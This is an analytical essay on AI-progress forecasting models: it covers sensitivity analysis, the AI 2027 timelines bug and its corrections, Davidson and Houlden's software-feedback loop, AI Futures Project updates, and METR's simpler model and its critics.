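| Nothing | 0.30 years | 1.7 years |
| Speedups at 5 and 25 | 0.34 years | 0.96 years |
| Base time at 4 years, if there is a gap | 0.32 years | 1.2 years |
| Chance of no gap at zero | 0.40 years | 1.9 years |

Learning the true speedups would cut the 90th percentile by more than eight months, and learning the base time would cut it by about five. Ruling out a zero gap would make the whole forecast later. If the speedups had a σ of 0.33, the base time would matter most.

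If all the base times are roughly lognormal and the speedup's σ stays at 0.95, the speedup's share of the variance falls from 62% in the first step to 19% in the second and 3% in the third. Better estimates of the speedup would therefore hardly narrow the forecast for artificial superintelligence.

These shares add up to 100% only when the inputs are independent. If a longer base time goes with a smaller speedup, learning one gives information about the other, and there is no single correct way to divide the shares between them. Fixing inputs one at a time can also miss pairs that matter only in combination.

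Forecasters have used similar methods for larger models. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a Monte Carlo analysis and a ranking of how much each parameter matters, which Epoch describes as superficial. It also repeats the Monte Carlo analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the computation needed to automate all productive tasks. Separate runs are a good way to present an input that people strongly disagree about, because readers can see the results of each view instead of a blend. METR found that one parameter moves the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which suggests that a single uncertain choice can outweigh all the others in a model with many inputs.

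### Speedups before the superhuman coder

A simulation can account for the uncertainty in every input and still use the wrong equation, as AI 2027's companion timelines forecast did. It calculates how many months of progress at the 2024 pace are still needed to reach the superhuman coder, then shortens that time to account for help from earlier AI systems. Unlike the takeoff forecast, it draws the speedups at random.

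In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. One objection was that the model, when run backwards, gave speedups below 1 before 2025. That would mean AI had slowed research, but the forecasters believed it had helped slightly.

The forecasters traced this to a bug in their code (*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, 2025). Lifland had meant to interpolate AI's extra contribution, the speedup minus 1, so that going from a 10% to a 20% speedup would be about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The code instead interpolated the speedup itself, which was typically 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for the superhuman coder.

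| Share of the work done | Speedup in the published code | Speedup Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The coder was typically about 60 months of progress away at the 2024 pace. If software supplies half of progress and computing power keeps growing as usual, that progress takes about 31 months with the published curve and 39 with the intended one. In the full simulation, fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months.

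Running the model backwards revealed the mistake. With the typical values, the published curve falls below 1 when run back less than three months' worth of progress from the start, whereas the intended curve never does. Drawing more values for the two endpoints wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because every run used the same wrong curve between them.

The same correction would hardly affect the takeoff forecast. For a speedup that rises from 5 to 25, interpolating the speedup minus 1 gives a wait of 0.41 years instead of 0.40. The choice of method matters mainly when the speedup starts close to 1, as it does in forecasts that begin with today's AI.

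Lifland's estimate of 8.5 is also higher than the takeoff forecast's estimate of 5 for the same milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the takeoff forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view. Starting the first step at 8.5 instead of 5 would shorten a 0.40-year wait to 0.29 years.

The forecasters admit to another mistake with the starting value. The 1.1 was the speed of research in 2025 relative to research without AI, but the model applied it to the 2024 pace. That pace already included a speedup of about 1.03 to 1.08, so the model counted some of AI's help twice.

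To check the corrected curve, the forecasters collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research. The curve fits these estimates reasonably well, but all six people had worked on the forecast or with the AI Futures Project. The check therefore shows that the curve now matches what people close to the project believe about the past, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a match with measured speedups.

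titotal had a more basic objection, that people shouldn't make life decisions using a model with neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good record of predicting data. titotal recommends plans that would work across a very wide range of AI futures. The forecasters’ reply is that people can't avoid taking a position. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is implicitly betting on when AI will change the job market, and they think a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone.

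The size of the corrections supports titotal's distrust of precise dates. Fixing the problems that titotal and Peter Johnson raised, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That was still high enough to matter for a decision in 2025, so the corrections changed the model's broad conclusion less than its date. The forecasters also partly agree with titotal that the model's intervals were too narrow. Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than either version of the model gave at publication, because he expected the factors it left out to delay arrival more than hasten it.

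According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's new model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did, in significant part because it assumes smaller speedups before full automation.

A forecaster who doubts a model's structure can include alternatives in the simulation, for example by choosing between two interpolation curves at random in each run. Stages missing from the model matter more than the choice of curve. An AI safety researcher who commented on the forecasters' reply thinks it more likely than not that superintelligence requires at least one more breakthrough in the underlying technology. Suppose the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher had a 50% chance of needing such a breakthrough, with a median extra wait of 3 years and a σ of 1 if it did. Even with the speedups fixed at 5 and 25, the median wait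 would rise from about four months to about a year, and the 90th percentile from one year to about seven.

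## Forecasts in which the speedup grows as AI improves

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a speedup for each milestone, and their simulation filled in the values between. Other forecasters calculate the speedup from AI's current capability, so that better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. The forecaster needs only a starting speedup and an estimate of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. But an error in either can compound as AI improves, so two forecasters who nearly agree about today's speedup can disagree by years about the arrival date.

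### Davidson and Houlden's loop

Davidson and Houlden's model begins when AI takes over all the research at an AI company and multiplies its research labour by 900. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from a loop:

1. The AI researchers improve the software.
2. Better software gives the company more research labour from the same chips. The model assumes that doubling the software doubles the labour.
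3. More labour makes software improve faster, but not in proportion. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace by 2^p, with p between 0.15 and 0.6.
4. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

Software counts as doubling when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in ability and thinking speed into an equivalent number of extra copies, which takes some guesswork.

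Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty. The returns parameter, r, measures this. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour so far doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles the software, and therefore the labour, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace by

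2^(p(1 − 1/r))

The next table shows how long the loop takes to produce three and six years of normal AI progress. It assumes an initial software speedup of 8, p = 0.3, and no limit on how good software can get.

| r | Change in pace with each doubling of software | Time for 3 years of progress | Time for 6 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27% slower | 5.2 years | 121 years |
| 0.9 | 2% slower | 10 months | 23 months |
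| 1 | none | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 3.5% faster | 8 months | 13 months |
| 3.6 | 16% faster | 5 months | 6 months |

Whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 makes little difference to the early dates. Forecasters who put r at 0.9 and 1.2 disagree about whether an intelligence explosion can sustain itself, but their dates for the first three years' worth of progress are only two months apart. The gap widens as the loop continues. A very low r affects the dates far more than a very high one, because it makes the second three years' worth of progress take more than a century.

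Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of r on Epoch AI's data about computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. After several adjustments, they choose a median of 1.2 and a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6. Under this distribution, r has a 58% chance of being above 1.

### The ceiling on software

If r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. With r = 1.2 and the other values in the table, this would take about two years and two months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model sets a ceiling, and r falls steadily as software approaches it. With a starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

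To estimate how far away the ceiling is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations and assume that training the first AI to automate research takes about 10^28. AI would then be 10,000 times less efficient than people at learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at 2 to 6 factors of ten. They think better data and learning algorithms could add another 4 to 10 factors of ten beyond the human brain. Recent progress has multiplied effective compute by about 10 a year, so the ceiling would be 6 to 16 years away at that pace.

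Those gains would be far larger than any on record. Davidson and Houlden note that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 100 in three years, and that Epoch AI reports no example much larger than this. Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate for the ceiling is a factor of a million.

### Why the first speedup matters so much

The initial software speedup ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. In the model, the pace of software progress is this initial speedup multiplied by a number that depends only on how good the software is. Doubling the initial speedup therefore halves the time each later stretch of progress takes. A stretch that takes a year at an initial speedup of 8 takes six months at 16 and four years at 2.

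Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation to see how often the loop would compress a given amount of progress into a short period. For the middle column below, I assume no feedback and no ceiling. The speedup is drawn from the same range of 2 to 32 and then stays constant.

| Progress and period | Constant speedup, no ceiling | Davidson and Houlden's model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within 1 year | 60% | 57% |
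| At least 10 years within 1 year | 17% | 18% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 0% | 12% |

Three years of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress, so a constant speedup must be at least 6 to produce it within a year. The chance of that is 60%, close to the full model's 57%. Over a whole year, the runs that the feedback speeds up roughly balance those that slow down or approach the ceiling, so the feedback mainly makes short bursts more likely. The 57% therefore depends more on the assumed speedup range of 2 to 32 than on the feedback.

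The ceiling also limits the larger figure. In four out of ten runs, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so those runs can't reach ten years of progress however fast research goes.

All these percentages apply only if AI has already automated AI research completely. A forecaster who gives full automation a 50% chance of happening by 2030 should give at most about a 29% chance that it happens by then and leads to three years of progress within a year.

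Davidson and Houlden advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously. Their model treats ability as a single number and doesn't represent any particular research method. It also assumes that more effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, which may be too optimistic if good training data becomes expensive to produce. They draw p and r independently, although both depend on how much labour contributes to research, so a run can combine the lowest p with the highest r. That combination implies that ideas get harder to find only a sixth as fast as in their central estimate.

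Their main conclusion still has support in a variant where automation arrives gradually, so that earlier AI systems make the easiest discoveries. Their rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

### Extrapolating the coding uplift

A forecaster also needs to know when the automation will arrive. AI Futures Project has a simple model for the automated coder, which assumes that AI's extra contribution to coding, the uplift minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate. If d is the doubling time,

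time = d × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1), and a target uplift of 20 for the automated coder. AI's contribution would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would therefore arrive in May 2028.

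The answer is very sensitive to the present uplift when that uplift is close to 1:

| Present uplift | Time to reach 20 | Time saved if the present uplift is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 33 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 3 weeks |
| 4 | 13 months | 1 week |

A programmer would barely notice the difference between an uplift of 1.04 and one of 1.14, but AI's contribution, the amount above 1, is three and a half times as large at 1.14. As the present uplift approaches 1, the forecast wait grows without limit. METR's later trial gave a range of 1.04 to 1.2, so for someone who relied on it alone, this input would add almost a year of uncertainty to the forecast.

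The target affects the wait less than the doubling time does. AI Futures Project's full model gives a median target of 32, which Kokotajlo lowers to 20 because AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people and still replace them. Using 32 would add less than four months to the wait, while a doubling time twice as long would double it.

Errors in the present uplift and the doubling time can also reinforce each other. Suppose the uplift was 1.25 seven months ago. If it is now 4, AI's contribution has doubled about every two months, and the uplift will reach 20 in about five months if the trend holds. If it is now only 2, the doubling time is three and a half months, and reaching 20 will take about fifteen months. A simulation that drew the two inputs independently would leave out this connection.

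A commenter on AI Futures Project's August post makes the more basic objection that making human programmers 20 times as productive doesn't show that AI could work without them. Under Amdahl's law, AI could produce that speedup by doing 95% of the work instantly, but the company still couldn't finish anything without programmers to do the rest. The uplift is a reasonable measure of progress towards an automated coder, but its arrival date also depends on whether AI can learn the last 5%.

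### How the speedup enters the AI Futures Model

In the full AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, so AI masters even the last few percent of tasks at some finite level of ability. The model combines the work of AI and human coders into one quantity, coding labour, which also determines the uplift. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. The resulting research improves software, with diminishing returns. Better software and larger training runs then produce a more capable AI, and the calculation repeats.

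Before the automated coder arrives, most of AI's help comes from coding. Afterwards, coding helps less and less, because researchers have to wait for computing power. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on the ratio of each doubling time of the research speedup to the previous one, which AI Futures Project calls b. A b below 1 means that each doubling takes less time than the last, much like an r above 1 in Davidson and Houlden's model. In the old AI 2027 forecast, b was about 0.7. In the median case of the new model, it is about 1.2 if research taste is the only thing that improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when b is 0.7 and almost four years when it is 1.2.

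This comparison makes the new model look slower than it is, because it also includes growth in computing power. It is also very uncertain. In the December 2025 version, b was below 1 in 38% of runs and no higher than AI 2027's value in 17%. That 17% rises to 35% among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

Lifland and Halstead adjusted the results for things the model leaves out. Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In August, Halstead instead changed the simulated dates. He gave every run a 25% chance of having at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, in case there are unknown steps that nobody can hurry.

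### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

With Lifland's median inputs, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the time horizon grew. In December 2025, the new model put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the larger difference of about five years as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
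| New estimates of other parameters, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The first row covers the corrections for diminishing returns and for overestimating the help from early AI systems. The interpolation bug caused about half of that overestimate.

A common equation for software research shows why diminishing returns matter so much:

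growth rate of software = research effort × (level of software)^(−β)

The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Suppose software normally improves fivefold each year, β is 0.5, and AI permanently doubles the research effort. The growth rate doubles at first, then falls back towards normal as the work gets harder. Software ends up four times as good as it would otherwise have been, a lead of about ten months. In the old model, the lead would have kept growing.

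The dates moved earlier again in 2026, and by April Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project attributes this to an updated version of METR's time-horizon tests, results from new models and a faster estimated trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. None of these reasons involved a new measurement of the speedup.

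In August the group added the coding uplift and AI companies' revenue as alternative ways to date the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives each author's overall forecast, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
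| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their 90th percentiles are up to forty years apart. Kokotajlo's estimates for time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. That is reasonable, but all three methods rely on the same model and his own judgement. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

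### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

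They used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
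| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with an AI speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The runs that the last method keeps are unusual. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026, which is why the date is so early. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the speedup grew more slowly in the runs that remained.

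The group could have weighted each run by how well it fits the evidence instead of discarding the other runs. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval, a run with a speedup of 1.3 should get about 70% as much weight as a run with a speedup of 1.7. The August model had far more runs near 1.3, so including them would make the forecast later.

The choice makes a large difference because the feedback magnifies its effect. Suppose the speedup of total progress was 1.2 in May 2026, and AI's contribution (the speedup minus 1) keeps growing by the same factor every six months. If the speedup reached 1.7 in November, the contribution grew 3.5-fold, and the speedup will be 9.6 a year later. If it reached only 1.3, the contribution grew 1.5-fold, and the speedup will be 1.7 a year later. METR's measurement can't reliably distinguish these two cases.

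Filtering also can't repair a mistake in the model itself. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had given the new evidence so little probability, but reached no strong conclusions. The agreement between methods isn't very reassuring either, since most rely on data from the same company over the same few months.

### Objections to a 2027 date

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think the hard part comes later, when AI has to learn skills for which data is scarce or success is difficult to judge. A superhuman AI researcher might not solve that problem quickly. This is a strong objection to the 35% to 65% forecast, but it hardly affects the forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

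Tadepalli's other objection does affect it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic may also have had more computing power for experiments. If that explains much of the faster progress, the speedup from AI is smaller than 1.7 and the loop is weaker. Future progress would then depend more on how many chips the company can buy.

Zvi agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people are reacting to the METR report because they failed to update on earlier evidence. If he is right, part of the sudden change in forecasts reflects evidence that was already available.

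Progress also looks slower in data from real work, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would suggest. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. This evidence bears more on when AI can work alone than on the present speedup, because AI can help researchers a lot without finishing long tasks alone. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work alone, so slow growth in real task lengths is a good reason to doubt the earliest dates.

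According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra is among the most alarmed by the recent evidence but also thinks the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

### METR's simpler model

METR's timelines model from February 2026 has weaker feedback, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours and deliberately made it cautious. In the model, AI never automates all the work, and research taste is not a separate skill that can become superhuman.

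The model uses the equation for diminishing returns given above. Labour follows Amdahl's law, rising by a factor of 1 / (1 − f) when AI automates a fraction f of the work. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve. At the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise f from 50% to 73%.

Automating 99% of the work multiplies labour by 100, but Kwa gives labour an exponent of only about 0.1 to 0.35, so software research becomes 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Most of the progress comes from growth in computing power and staff, which would continue without AI's help.

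Because Kwa's model is simple, it is easy to see that the date depends most on two inputs, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra ability it takes to automate more work. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, a later date requires pessimistic values for both inputs.

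METR's later measurement at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with this model. If AI speeds up total progress by a factor of 1.7, it speeds up software progress by a factor of about 2.4. To do that, AI would already have to automate about 92% of the research, even with Kwa's highest exponent for labour. The middle of his ranges implies only about 56% by November 2026. Either AI does much more of the work than he assumed, extra labour is more useful than he assumed, or the measured speedup is too high. Either of the first two would make 2032 look too late.

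Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI's improvements did not yet generate enough extra research to keep progress going at the same pace without more people, chips or data. In Kwa's model, partial automation can fall far short of that point. When AI does half of the research, doubling the software raises labour by only about 13%, while Davidson and Houlden assume it rises by 100% once AI does all of the research. Within Kwa's ranges, progress always slows if computing power and human staff stop growing.

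Even if AI already makes research go twice as fast, an AI company may still depend on new chips to maintain that pace. A forecast that extends today's acceleration to a superhuman AI researcher has to assume either that the supply of chips will keep growing or that the feedback from better AI to faster research will soon become strong enough to replace that growth.
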